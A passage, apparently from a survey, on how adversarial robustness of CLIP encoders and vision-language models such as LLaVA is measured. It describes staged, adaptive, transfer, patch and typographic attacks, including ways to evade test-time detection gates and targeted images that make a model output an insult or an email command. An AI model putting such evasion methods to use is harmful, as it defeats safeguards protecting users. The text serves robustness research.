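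The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that certification suits single components such as the image encoder, and that certifying text generation and instruction-following end to end remains difficult. The robustness figures for LLaVA and OpenFlamingo in the preceding sections all come from attacks, so they are upper bounds.

### The same model under different attacks

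Two tests by Malik and colleagues show how loose such a bound can be. Both attacked the same models with a budget of 8/255. The single attack ran 100 steps of APGD against one human caption or answer, while the staged attack used several. The figures are averages over two captioning and four question-answering datasets.

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 7B | Captions, single attack (CIDEr) | Captions, staged attack | Questions, single attack (%) | Questions, staged attack |
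|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 5.1 | 1.1 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 39.0 | 13.0 | 25.9 | 14.2 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 64.1 | 41.6 | 32.5 | 25.9 |

The staged attack cut FARE's caption score by two thirds and AdvXLCLIP-L's by about a third. The weaker single attack ranked the two models correctly but understated the gap between them. It also made an undefended model look partly robust. On VQAv2, LLaVA with the original CLIP scored 26.3% under the single attack and zero under the staged one.

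Schlarmann and colleagues designed the staged approach. For captions, it works as follows:

1. Run 100 steps of APGD at half precision against one of the image's five human captions.
2. Score the model's new caption. If its CIDEr score is below 10 on COCO, or below 2 on Flickr30k, stop attacking that image.
3. Repeat with the other human captions on the images that remain.
4. Attack the survivors at single precision, starting from the most damaging perturbation found so far.

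Half precision stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32. It is faster, but very small gradients can round to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction in which to change those pixels. Using the slower 32-bit calculation only for the hardest images reduces the total computation.

On 200 COCO images at 4/255, OpenFlamingo with FARE scored 55.6 under an older attack and 21.7 under the staged one. The older attack took about five hours on average and the staged one 40 minutes, so computation is a poor guide to an attack's strength. The older attack already used single precision, so most of the difference probably comes from the staged attack's extra captions. If an attack makes only one correct caption improbable, the model can still write another.

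Attack success also depends on the number of steps. Targeted attacks on the undefended LLaVA at 2/255 succeeded much less often with 500 steps than with 10,000, and the difference varied with the target sentence. With 500 steps, the attack produced an insult on all 25 images but a command to send an email on only seven. No targeted attack succeeded against FARE at 4/255, but Malik and colleagues found that such attacks largely succeeded against their retrained FARE encoder at 8/255.

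### Changing the prompt

One proposed defence changes only the text prompt. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that this made undefended models more robust, but they used a single APGD attack. Malik and colleagues repeated the test with the staged attack and four prompt changes. In two, they told the model that the image might be, or certainly was, adversarial. In the other two, they put random characters or random sentences before the question.

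Under the staged attack, the wording changes gave undefended models only marginal gains, but they helped more when the image encoder was already robust. New wording, like PDA's paraphrases of the user's question, can't restore information the image encoder has lost.

### AutoAttack

For classifiers, AutoAttack reduces the risk that a researcher chooses an attack that happens to suit the defence. Croce and Hein published it in 2020. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail:

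- APGD with the usual classification loss.
- APGD with a loss based on the differences between class scores.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that help, without using gradients.

The second loss deals with a specific failure. If a model's scores are very large, its probability for the correct class is almost exactly 1, and the gradient of the usual loss can round to zero. The model looks robust even if a small change would flip its answer. The alternative loss is

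L = −(s_y − s_t) / (s₁ − ½(s₃ + s₄))

where s_y is the score of the correct class, s_t that of the wrong class the attack is aiming for, and s₁, s₃ and s₄ the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves L unchanged, so overconfidence no longer hides the gradient.

The name "AutoAttack" does not always refer to all four attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues stated that they used only the two versions of APGD. Wang and colleagues used the same pair to test DAFT and called it AutoAttack. This shorter test lacks Square Attack, which exposed the misleading gradients in some TRADES models. The loss in the second version of APGD also needs at least four classes, so Schlarmann and colleagues ran only the first version on PCAM, which has two.

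### Why generated text is harder to score

AutoAttack has no direct equivalent for generative VLMs. An attack on a classifier changes the same class scores that determine the answer. An attack on a generative VLM is meant to reduce the score of the text the model writes, but the captioning metric CIDEr has no gradient with respect to the pixels, so the attack lowers the probability of a reference caption instead.

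The scores also measure the text's correctness imperfectly. CIDEr gives a low score to a correct caption in unusual words but takes little off a caption that calls a frisbee a plate. The exact-match rule for targeted attacks misses replies that change a word but keep the attacker's meaning. In one test, Malik and colleagues instead asked GPT-4 whether each description correctly identified the main object. This method allows for different wording but misses errors about the rest of the picture.

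### Sample sizes, budgets and baselines

Attacks on generative VLMs are slow, so tests often use 500 images per dataset. With that many images, a robust accuracy of 30% has a margin of error of about four points either way. Comparing two models on the same images is more precise, but not by much if the models often disagree. If one model is right and the other wrong on 100 of the 500 images, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly four points. Many of the differences between fine-tuning methods on any one dataset are smaller than that.

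Averaging over many datasets reduces this error but not other kinds. In zero-shot classification at 4/255, DAFT leads FARE by an average of 1.4 points across 11 datasets of 1,000 images each, so the choice of images is unlikely to explain the lead. But DAFT ranges from 2.4 points behind FARE on satellite photographs to 5.6 points ahead on pet breeds, which alone supply about a third of the total gain. The margin of error also does not cover chance differences between training runs.

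With the same budget, an attacker can change more pixel values in a larger image. A 336 × 336 image has 2.25 times as many as a 224 × 224 one. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked most datasets at 224 × 224 but three at their original, smaller sizes. In CIFAR-10, one of the three, images are 32 × 32, so the attacker could change only 3,072 values instead of 150,528.

Encoder size can affect robust accuracy more than the choice of method. With a training and test budget of 4/255, FARE averaged 21.9% with ViT-B/32 and 32.4% with ViT-L/14. Training details matter too, so a new method's lead depends partly on how well the older methods were trained. Schlarmann and colleagues retrained TeCoA on ViT-B/32 at 1/255 with the same amount of computation as the original training run, but with fewer passes through the data and more attack steps per image. Robust accuracy on ImageNet rose from 35.8% to 53.2%,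 although the average on other datasets stayed at 38.2%.

These choices have a cumulative effect on the reported score. The next table lists published COCO scores for LLaVA with a FARE encoder, all with a budget of 4/255 in both training and testing.

| Test by | Clean (CIDEr) | Attacked (CIDEr) | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues | 102.4 | 40.9 | Staged attack, 500 attacked images |
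| Wang and colleagues (DAFT) | 107.8 | 45.2 | FARE retrained on COCO, two-stage attack, 1,000 images |
| *Double Visual Defense* | 106.8 | 52.8 | Staged attack, 500 images |
| Malik and colleagues | 108.7 | 67.2 | FARE retrained at 336 × 336, single attack |
| Hossain and Imteaj | 119.4 | 83.5 | Attack settings not stated |

The highest score under attack is twice the lowest, and this difference is larger than the one most papers report between their own method and FARE. Scores from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even when the method and budget have the same names.

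### What an average hides

FARE's average robust accuracy of 32.4% for ViT-L/14 covers 13 datasets, with results ranging from 2.6% on aircraft models to 74.4% on STL-10, a set of pictures in ten broad classes. Someone who needs to identify aircraft gets almost no protection from this encoder. A plain average also gives a percentage point the same weight on every dataset, although random guessing would score about 50% on PCAM and less than 1% on car models.

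Robust accuracy also reflects both errors caused by the attack and errors the model would have made anyway, so clean accuracy is needed to tell a fragile model from one that was already poor at the task. In classifying car models, FARE's accuracy falls from 63.8% to 12.7% under attack, so only about a fifth of its correct answers stay correct. On STL-10, it falls from 96.0% to 74.4%, and more than three quarters stay correct.

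### Which models the figures describe

Most of these results come from CLIP classifiers, LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, though a few cover newer models, such as the AdPO tests on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5. These models have public weights, so researchers can compute gradients through the whole model. Outsiders can't run the same attacks on proprietary models, so they have to rely on transfer attacks, or send the model many slightly different images and learn from its replies.

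Transfer attacks can make a fragile model look safe. Malik and colleagues crafted images with a budget of 8/255 against LLaVA with the original CLIP, then tested them on a version with FARE. That version scored 114.1 on COCO, close to its clean score of 117.9, but only 19.1 when they attacked it directly with the same budget. The result also depends on the source model. Images crafted against the FARE version lowered the original LLaVA's score from 126.5 to 44.9, while images crafted against a version with the unrelated AdvXL-H encoder lowered it only to 111.8. All these versions shared a language model, so the relationship between the image encoders seems to matter most. An outsider who doesn't know which encoder a proprietary model uses can't tell whether a transfer attack failed because the model is robust or because the source was a poor choice.

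A successful transfer attack is much more informative than a failed one, because one harmful image is enough to prove a weakness. Xia and colleagues cite two attacks from 2025, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, that craft an image against several public encoders at once. They report targeted success rates above 90% in image captioning against proprietary models such as GPT-4o. Secret weights therefore did not protect those models, but the results do not give a success rate for their successors. Attacks that rely on queries face further obstacles, since a provider can limit requests or block an account that sends thousands of nearly identical pictures. The provider can also change the model behind a product at any time, which makes a published result hard to repeat.

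## Attackers who know the defence

Most published scores for CLIP's test-time defences, including those for SCC and TTC, come from attacks on the model alone. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence and targets the whole defended system.

### What the attacker knows

Let f be the model, D the defence and r the random choices that D makes, such as which noise to add. An attacker who ignores the defence looks for

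max over δ of L( f(x + δ), y )

and an adaptive attacker looks for

max over δ of the average over r of L( f(D(x + δ, r)), y )

In both cases, δ must stay within the perturbation budget. Attackers can also know part of the defence:

| Attacker | Knowledge | Target of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Model-only | The base model's weights | The base model |
| Defence-aware | Also the kind of defence, such as added noise | An imitation of the defended system |
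| Full-knowledge | Every weight and setting, but not the random draws | The defended system |

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) apply the full-knowledge standard in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. Papers on CLIP often use "white-box" for the model-only attacker instead. *TAPT* (2024) defines a white-box attacker as one with full access to the model's parameters, and Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, assume full access to CLIP's parameters, but neither definition mentions the defence. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, describe a white-box adversary whose attack "does not observe the defensive intervention". In their study of LLaVA, they call an attacker with the same knowledge "black-box". Readers therefore can't tell from the label alone whether the attacker in a test knew the defence.

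An attack that works well against the model alone can work poorly against the model and its defence together. In the earlier circle example, "cat" is at 0°, "dog" at 37°, the boundary at 18° and the clean photograph at 16°. Suppose a defence detects any attack that moves the embedding by more than 4°, and then turns the embedding back by 10°. An attacker who knows only the model pushes the photograph as far as the budget allows, to 21°. The defence detects this and returns it to 11°, so the answer is "cat". An attacker who also knows the defence's rule stops at 19°. The defence doesn't detect this 3° move, so the answer is "dog".

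### Obfuscated gradients

An adaptive attack normally needs gradients through the defence. Some defences make those gradients useless even though images that fool the model still exist, a problem known as obfuscated gradients. Models trained with logit pairing had this problem because their loss surfaces were bumpy, and test-time defences can cause it in other ways.

A threshold in a defence can deprive an attacker of useful gradients. TTC, the counterattack defence, intervenes when weak noise moves the embedding by less than 0.2 of its length. If an attacker raises this ratio from 0.15 to 0.19, the decision stays the same, so its gradient doesn't show that the threshold is near. Random noise in a defence makes the gradient change every time the attacker computes it. Defences that run many optimisation steps can also make gradients shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control.

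The standard way to attack a randomised defence is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws. Suppose the true slope of the loss for one pixel value is 1, and the randomness adds an error with a standard deviation of 5. A single draw then gives the correct sign only 58% of the time. Averaging 100 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.5 and gives the correct sign 98% of the time, but takes 100 times as much computation.

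Evaluators use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for defence steps that have no useful gradient. They run the real defence to get the model's answer, but replace the step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For example, a defence might round pixel values to multiples of eight. Both 121 and 123 become 120, so the exact gradient at 122 is zero. Over larger changes, the output roughly follows the input, so BPDA can treat the rounding as if it left the value unchanged, which gives the attack a usable direction.

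Both methods are approximations, so an attack that uses them can still fail on a vulnerable system. Croce and colleagues warn that BPDA can be weak against defences with many steps. They got better results against one such defence by averaging the gradients at all the intermediate images it produced.

### Nine defences for image classifiers

Croce and colleagues re-tested nine test-time defences for ordinary image classifiers, not CLIP. They adapted the attack to each defence and found that every published robustness figure was too high. The table covers the eight defences they tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. "Classifier alone" is the classifier's robust accuracy without the test-time defence.

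| What the defence does | Reported (%) | Measured (%) | Classifier alone (%) | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the image until altered views of it agree | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Repairs the image in one step, using a learned objective | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| Adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |
| Repairs the image until a detector rates it clean | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
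| Passes the features through a stabilising layer | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Repairs the image by comparing its views with other images | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Counterattacks the classifier's prediction | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Raises confidence in the classifier's prediction | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |

For the ninth defence, the evaluators trained their own model and tested it at a perturbation bound of 2/255. Accuracy was 34.5% when they attacked only the underlying classifier and 5.6% under an adaptive attack.

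The defences that kept more than 40% accuracy all used a classifier that was already robust. None made it more robust, and four made it less so. Where the classifier had little or no robustness of its own, the defended system usually lost most of its reported accuracy. The best of these systems, which uses a generative model, still fell from 69.7% to 33.7% when the attack averaged over 200 random draws per step. This is worrying for CLIP, because most of its test-time defences protect an encoder with almost no robustness of its own.

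The defence that raises confidence changes the image to make the classifier more certain of its current answer, so the answer almost never changes. High confidence flattens the loss, which weakens attacks that rely on it, and accuracy under those attacks can rise without any real protection. When Croce and colleagues used RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, accuracy fell to 66.6% with or without the defence.

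The counterattack is a forerunner of TTC. Xing and colleagues note one important difference, which is that the earlier method used adversarially trained models, while TTC uses plain CLIP. If the counterattack fails, plain CLIP offers less protection than an adversarially trained model would.

Croce and colleagues also found that AutoAttack, the standard suite for fixed models, can overstate a defence's robustness. By default, it returns the original image when it fails to fool the model, so if evaluators craft images on a robust classifier and then test the defended system on them, many of those images are clean. The stabilising layer scored 60.9% on images from AutoAttack, but 52.2% on images from APGD that kept the unsuccessful perturbations.

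### Six defences for CLIP

*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, reports similar problems with CLIP. According to its abstract, six recent defences fail under basic adaptive attacks, and their published robustness is substantially overestimated. The paper attributes this to a shared assumption that a measurement can separate clean images from attacked ones. Each defence uses such a measurement to decide whether to keep or change the model's prediction.

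The proposed attack, CLIP-MAD (Manipulating Assumed Difference), manipulates that measurement. It avoids computationally intensive gradient calculations through the full defence and can be added to existing attacks. In tests on 13 datasets, it markedly reduced the robustness of six test-time defences. The abstract does not name them, but its description fits the gates of TTC, ATAC and drift gating.

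Researchers choose a gate's threshold using images from ordinary attacks, which aren't designed to keep the gate's measurement low. The gate may separate those images from clean ones almost perfectly and still miss images that an attacker has tuned to pass it.

ReACT-CLIP uses a gate to detect attacked images. The gate compares how far weak and strong noise move an image's embedding, and measures how much the prediction changes when the image is slightly altered. It leaves 95.4% of clean images alone and catches 93.2% of attacks at a perturbation budget of 1/255 and at least 99.8% at larger budgets. All these attacks target plain CLIP, so the detection rates don't show how well the gate detects attacks designed to evade it.

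The accuracy figures also suggest that the attacks were too weak. Under ten steps of PGD, ReACT-CLIP's average accuracy over 12 datasets was 58.5% at 1/255, 61.0% at 4/255 and 59.8% at 16/255. Accuracy under the strongest possible attack can't rise with the budget, so at 16/255 it is at most 58.5%. Malik and colleagues explain that weak attacks are harder to tell from clean images. An attacker who knew this would choose a smaller change or shape a larger one to look equally harmless. The tested attacks gained nothing from their extra budget, so the nearly constant accuracy is little evidence of what an adaptive attacker could do with it.

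A more elaborate gate appears in a defence by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*. They first measure the average direction in which PGD shifts the activations inside one of CLIP's layers. From this they derive a trigger direction t in which clean images show little activity, and edit the layer's weights W so that movement along t produces a signal in a chosen output direction y:

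W′ = W + y tᵀ / ‖t‖²

They set t to length 5 and y to length 40. If an activation moves a distance s along t, the edit adds a signal eight times as long (40 · s/5 = 8s). The defence intervenes when the signal reaches 1.93, which corresponds to a movement of about 0.24 if the original weights contribute nothing.

Over 16 datasets, this raised average accuracy under PGD at 1/255 from 1.0% to 52.3%. The threat model limits the change to the pixels but does not specify whether the attacker knows about the edited layer. An attacker who has the edited weights can compute the signal's gradient and try to keep the movement below 0.24 while letting the activation move in other directions. An adaptive test is needed to show whether the attack still works with that restriction.

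### Adaptive tests of ATAC and TTC

Su and Balogh did test ATAC, their own defence, against full-knowledge attackers. ATAC corrects an embedding when its differences from those of altered views point in a consistent direction. They designed two attacks that use all its settings:

- Avoid makes the differences less consistent, so that ATAC leaves the image alone, while raising plain CLIP's loss.
- Lure makes the differences more consistent, so that ATAC intervenes, while raising the loss of the whole system. It uses EOT.

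They also ran two adaptive attacks on TTC. The stronger one, which Xing and colleagues proposed, searches for images whose embeddings the counterattack can barely move. All the attacks in the table had a budget of 4/255, and the figures are robust accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | ATAC, ordinary PGD | ATAC, Avoid | ATAC, Lure | TTC, ordinary PGD | TTC, stronger adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
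| CIFAR-100 | 86.3 | 11.3 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Caltech256 | 90.9 | 47.5 | 15.8 | 27.3 | 4.6 |
| Pet breeds | 87.5 | 45.8 | 10.8 | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| Car models | 70.8 | 18.3 | 4.2 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| EuroSAT | 66.6 | 9.2 | 6.3 | 13.6 | 0.8 |
| Textures | 76.1 | 15.4 | 3.3 | 11.4 | 0.4 |
| Average | 79.7 | 24.6 | 7.7 | 16.5 | 1.1 |

The last row averages the figures above it. The published averages for ATAC are slightly lower, at 76.7%, 24.3% and 7.2%.

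Lure removes about nine tenths of ATAC's robust accuracy. An attacker could lower it further by trying both attacks on each image and keeping whichever worked. Su and Balogh call the remaining robustness nontrivial, and it does exceed TTC's. They also count the attack's running time in ATAC's favour, but an attack takes only 0.65 seconds per image on ATAC and about 0.15 on TTC, and neither is long enough to deter an attacker.

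Under the adaptive test, ATAC loses its apparent lead in robustness over the fine-tuned encoders in the same study, which were trained on Tiny-ImageNet with attacks of 4/255. On these six datasets, TeCoA averaged 6.8% under direct attack and PMG-AFT 7.6%, about the same as ATAC under Lure, though better fine-tuned encoders would be harder to match. ATAC is still more accurate on clean images, averaging 57.3% compared with 32.5% for TeCoA and 34.1% for PMG-AFT.

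Su and Balogh were surprised that Avoid did less damage than Lure, since escaping the correction should help an attacker. They explain that raising the loss tends to shift the embedding in a consistent direction, while avoiding detection requires an inconsistent shift, so the two aims conflict. Gates can therefore make an attack harder, even if they don't stop it.

### TAPT's adaptive tests

TAPT (test-time adversarial prompt tuning) adjusts CLIP's visual and text prompts for each image. It makes the predictions for different views of the image more confident and uses an alignment loss to bring the features of attacked images closer to those of clean ones. *TAPT* reports accuracy under two adaptive attacks, averaged over 11 datasets. In the first, the attacker knows about the defence and varies the image during the attack so that the result carries over to the adjusted model. Accuracy was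 50.1%, about the same as under ordinary PGD. In the second, the attack also targets the alignment loss, and accuracy fell to 46.3%.

This seems much better than ATAC's result, but the attack was probably weaker. Its published description covers CLIP's similarity loss and the alignment loss, but not the term that makes predictions more confident, which improves robustness more than the alignment loss does. On ImageNet, robust accuracy was 21.2% with a fixed prompt, 28.7% with the alignment loss alone, 38.3% with the confidence term alone and 48.2% with both. A full-knowledge test would need to include the confidence term and account for how the prompts change in response to the attacked image.

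Accounting for the alignment loss helped the attacker, lowering accuracy by nearly four points. *TAPT* nevertheless argues that the defence creates a dilemma because attackers do badly if they ignore it and weaken their attack if they account for it. The paper also notes that the stronger attack converges much more slowly. That is a reason to run the attack for longer before drawing conclusions.

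### Random noise in LLaVA

Malik and colleagues studied the same question in LLaVA, a generative VLM, using the original CLIP encoder. Their defence added uniform or Gaussian noise to every image before the model processed it. To test the defence, they combined the staged attack from the previous section with EOT, averaging the loss over several noisy copies of each image. The range of noise in the attack included the range used in the defence.

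Even so, the noise raised captioning and question-answering scores from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, and performance on clean images stayed largely intact. The noise seems to help by bringing an attacked image's features closer to those of its clean version. Their similarity rose from 0.53 without noise to 0.71 with strong noise. In a model with adversarial training, the similarity was about 0.95 at every noise level, which left little room for noise to improve it.

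Despite this result, Malik and colleagues state that the improvement does not extend to "fully white-box adaptive adversaries", and they recommend noise only as a practical black-box defence. They don't explain exactly what such an attacker would do differently. In their test, the attacker knew the type of noise but not the random values drawn. By the standard of Croce and colleagues, even an attacker with full knowledge of the defence doesn't know those values. So either the fully adaptive attacker also knows them, or the EOT attack was not the strongest possible.

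An attacker who knows which noise was drawn can treat the noisy picture as an ordinary image and attack it directly. A defender can prevent this by drawing new noise for each use. The other possibility is harder to rule out, because EOT takes a lot of computation on generative models. With ten draws per step, 100 steps against each of five captions would take 5,000 forward and backward passes through a model with seven billion parameters. A test with few draws may therefore miss perturbations that an attacker using more draws would find.

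Drawing new noise for each query also gives the attacker repeated chances. If an image on a website has a 10% chance of misleading the model at each viewing, and the draws are independent, the chance that it misleads the model for at least one of 20 users is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. An average score under attack describes the risk to one user, and the risk that at least one of many users is affected can be much higher.

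### Is an uninformed attacker realistic?

Malik and colleagues, who proposed drift gating, defend the use of model-only attacks. They argue that real attackers rely on publicly available models and don't know which defence a user has added. They also point out that earlier defences were tested the same way. *ReACT-CLIP* makes a similar argument.

The argument has some force, because someone who publishes an altered photograph for strangers to find can't know what software each of them uses. A defence that stops images crafted against plain CLIP would protect those strangers, even if a determined attacker could defeat it.

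Malik and colleagues add that the assumption suits drift gating in particular, because the gate uses noise only for detection and the repair works on the original image. Keeping noise out of the repair does not help against an attacker who shapes the image to pass the detector. They also tested PGD with EOT, and the mean of clean and robust accuracy fell by only one to three points. Clean accuracy does not depend on the attack, so robust accuracy fell by twice as much, about five points in the worst case. They describe their attacks as targeting plain CLIP before any defence, so averaging over noise does not attack the gate.

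A popular defence is also hard to keep secret. The code for ReACT-CLIP is public, and attackers have a reason to study any defence in a widely used product. They don't need to know exactly which defence a user has, because they can craft an image that works against several likely ones, as they already do with image encoders.

If it is fair to test a defence against an attacker who doesn't know about it, every method should be tested that way, including fine-tuning. LLaVA with a FARE encoder easily withstood transfer attacks of this kind. Comparisons that attack only the fine-tuned models directly, such as the one between SCC and TeCoA, give the test-time methods an advantage.

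In the drift-gating results, TTC with the new gate had a robust accuracy of 69.6% on eight datasets, compared with 25.9% for FARE and 49.9% for ΔCLIP. The attacker had full knowledge of the FARE and ΔCLIP encoders, so these figures can't show which method would protect a user better against the same attacker.

### Why a fixed encoder is easier to test

An adversarially trained encoder computes the same function every time, and its gradients pass through ordinary network layers. An attacker who has the weights knows the whole defence, so the model-only and full-knowledge attacks are identical. Researchers can compare many such encoders with the same suite of attacks. RobustBench, a public benchmark for robust classifiers, compares models this way. It excludes models that have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimisation on each input, because its standard attacks can't measure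 their robustness reliably.

An evaluator can still misjudge a fixed encoder, as happened with the worst TRADES runs, but doesn't have to invent a new attack for each one. Testing a fixed encoder is also faster. When a defence takes hundreds of times as long to run as the classifier, each step of an attack on it is also hundreds of times slower, which tempts researchers to test fewer images or stop early.

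Unlike the other kind of defence, drift gating leaves the prediction unprotected if an attacker gets past the gate, because it works only with a fragile encoder.

### What a sound evaluation includes

Croce and colleagues recommend several complementary tests:

1. Craft images on the underlying model and try them on the defended system. Keep the perturbations that failed on the underlying model, because they may still fool the system.
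2. Run attacks that use only the system's scores or labels, such as Square Attack and RayS, and compare the results with those for the model alone.
3. Attack the full system with gradients, using several losses and restarts.
4. If the gradients fail, try different approximations with BPDA.
5. If the defence is random, use EOT or fix the random seed. Fixing it shows how much of the robustness depends on chance. For one of the nine defences, this lowered accuracy from 58.4% to 56.4%.
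6. Design an attack for the particular defence. If it does worse than an ordinary attack, improve it, because an adaptive attacker can always fall back on the ordinary one.

The attacks on ATAC suggest that a defence with a gate should be tested against both attacks that keep the gate from acting and attacks that make the repair fail. As with AutoAttack, an image should count as robust only if every attack on it fails. Evaluators should also increase the number of steps and random draws until accuracy stops falling, and report how many of each they used.

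A fair comparison gives the attacker equal knowledge of every method. It should include a well-trained robust encoder with and without the test-time defence, and report the clean accuracy and running time of each.

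## Image changes outside the perturbation budget

Adversarial training aims to keep the model's output correct, or close to the original, as long as no pixel value changes by more than ε. Once a value changes by more than that, the training gives no reason to expect either result. Attackers outside a laboratory can ignore the limit and change every pixel by more than ε, or leave most of the image alone and put something new in one corner.

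### Larger budgets

Suppose an attacked image differs from the original by 8/255. The image halfway between them is at most 4/255 from each, so an encoder trained at 4/255 should give it nearly the same embedding as the original. To resist the full change, the encoder would need to be equally stable around the halfway image, but it was trained to be stable only around ordinary images. Any robustness at 8/255 is a by-product of this training and has to be measured experimentally.

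The table shows COCO caption scores from Malik and colleagues for LLaVA with different encoders. FARE, ViT-B/16 and AdvXL-G were all trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 7B | 4/255, single attack | 8/255, single attack | 8/255, staged attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 12.9 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| ViT-B/16, attacked ImageNet images only | 53.5 | 29.3 | 11.3 |
| FARE | 67.2 | 48.6 | 17.9 |
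| AdvXL-G | 95.5 | 72.2 | 45.3 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 102.3 | 81.0 | 53.1 |

Under the single attack, robustness declines gradually as perturbations exceed the training budget. Doubling the attack budget lowers FARE's score by 28%, AdvXL-G's by 24% and the small ViT-B/16's by 45%. Adversarial instruction tuning at 4/255 also helps against larger perturbations. Under the staged attack, it raised VQAv2 accuracy by 3.2 points at 4/255 and 5.2 points at 8/255.

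The limit is sharper for targeted attacks. FARE resisted them at 4/255 but lost most of that resistance at 8/255, where LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-L still resisted them. At 16/255, more than half of the attacks succeeded even against ΔCLIP, which was trained at up to 8/255, until Wang and colleagues added adversarial instruction tuning. Changes of 16/255 are often visible as grain or faint patterns, but a user who sees a grainy picture on a website can't tell from the grain alone that someone has tampered with it.

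### Patches of unlimited strength

A patch attack changes only a small region of the image but can set the pixels there to any value. The attacker can print the patch and stick it to an object. A printed patch has to work from different angles and distances and in different light, so the attacker optimises it over many simulated views, much as EOT averages over a defence's random draws.

In the weighted sum from the first section, with weights of average size m, changing all 150,528 values of an image by 4/255 shifts the score by about 2,361m. A patch on a mid-grey picture can move each value by half the full range, so it needs to change only about 4,700 values to produce the same shift. That many values fit in a square of 40 × 40 pixels, or 3% of the picture.

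Training against small changes throughout the image may give some protection against patches, because it favours models whose weights have a small total size. But it does not penalise concentrating those weights in one place, which makes a patch attack more effective. For example, two linear models can have the same total weight, one with it spread evenly over the image and the other with it concentrated in a single region covering 3% of the image. An attack of 4/255 on every pixel shifts both models' scores equally. A patch over that region shifts the evenly weighted model's score by about the same amount, but it shifts the concentrated model's score about 32 times as far.

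Real encoders are not linear, so this calculation can't predict how well they resist patches. The tests of TeCoA, FARE and ΔCLIP in the earlier sections don't measure this either, because they all limited the change to each pixel value. A patch test would need its own attack, limited by the size and position of the patch instead of by ε.

### Written words

A patch can work without optimised pixels if the model recognises text. In a typographic attack, someone places a misleading word in the scene, and the model outputs that word instead of identifying the object. The attacker can write the word by hand and doesn't need to know the model's weights.

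*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,162 photographs of everyday objects beside sticky notes with unrelated handwritten words, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". The photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words, some relevant to driving, such as "no left turn". The researchers also made a version with the writing covered in the note's own colour, as a clean comparison, and another with typed words in place of the handwriting.

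CLIP-type models had to choose between the object's name and the word written in the image, so guessing would score 50%. Across 99 such models, handwritten words lowered accuracy by 26 points on average and typed words by 36. The generative models chose between the same two options in a multiple-choice question.

| Model | Writing covered (%) | Handwritten word visible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L/14 at 336 × 336 | 99.2 | 33.9 |
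| CLIPA, same design, other training data | 99.6 | 74.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B with OpenAI's CLIP | 97.2 | 54.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B with CLIPA | 89.7 | 45.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

OpenAI's CLIP labeled the image with the written word about two times in three. The weakest models were barely affected. One ViT-B/32 trained on a smaller web collection scored 89.3% with the writing covered and 91.0% with it visible, probably because it had never learned to recognize written words. More training data can make a model more vulnerable. A ViT-B/16 trained on a smaller version of the DataComp collection scored 80.1% on images with the handwritten words visible, but one trained on a larger version scored 68.4%.

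Training data also affects vulnerability. A ViT-B/16 trained on an unfiltered web collection scored 88.7%, while one trained on images that OpenAI's CLIP had selected as best matching their captions scored 71.2%. Westerhoff and colleagues infer that this filter passes CLIP's vulnerability on to the new model. This is probably because CLIP rates images highly when they contain the words of their captions, so the new model sees more images that it can match to their captions just by reading the text in them.

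FARE's loss can't correct this kind of error. It trains the encoder to match the original CLIP's embedding of each image, and for a photograph of a clock with a "taxi" note, that embedding may already be closer to "taxi" than to "clock". A perfectly trained FARE encoder would then make the same mistake, even when the pixels are changed slightly.

### Why a better encoder did not help LLaVA

CLIPA lost 25 points to the handwritten words and OpenAI's CLIP lost 65, but replacing CLIP with CLIPA in LLaVA-1.5 did not make the model more robust to them. Westerhoff and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with CLIPA as its image encoder, using the standard procedure. The new model lost 44 points, slightly more than the original's 42, and was also worse on clean photographs. Its results on two other sets of typographic attacks were within about a point of the original's.

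The CLIP test uses only the embedding of the whole image, while LLaVA relies on the patch vectors. An encoder can give the word little weight in the whole-image embedding and still represent it clearly in the patches that show it. LLaVA's scores on questions about text in images fit this explanation. It scored 45.6% with CLIPA and 46.9% with OpenAI's CLIP, so the writing still reached the language model almost intact. This was a single experiment with one small language model and no tuning of the training settings.

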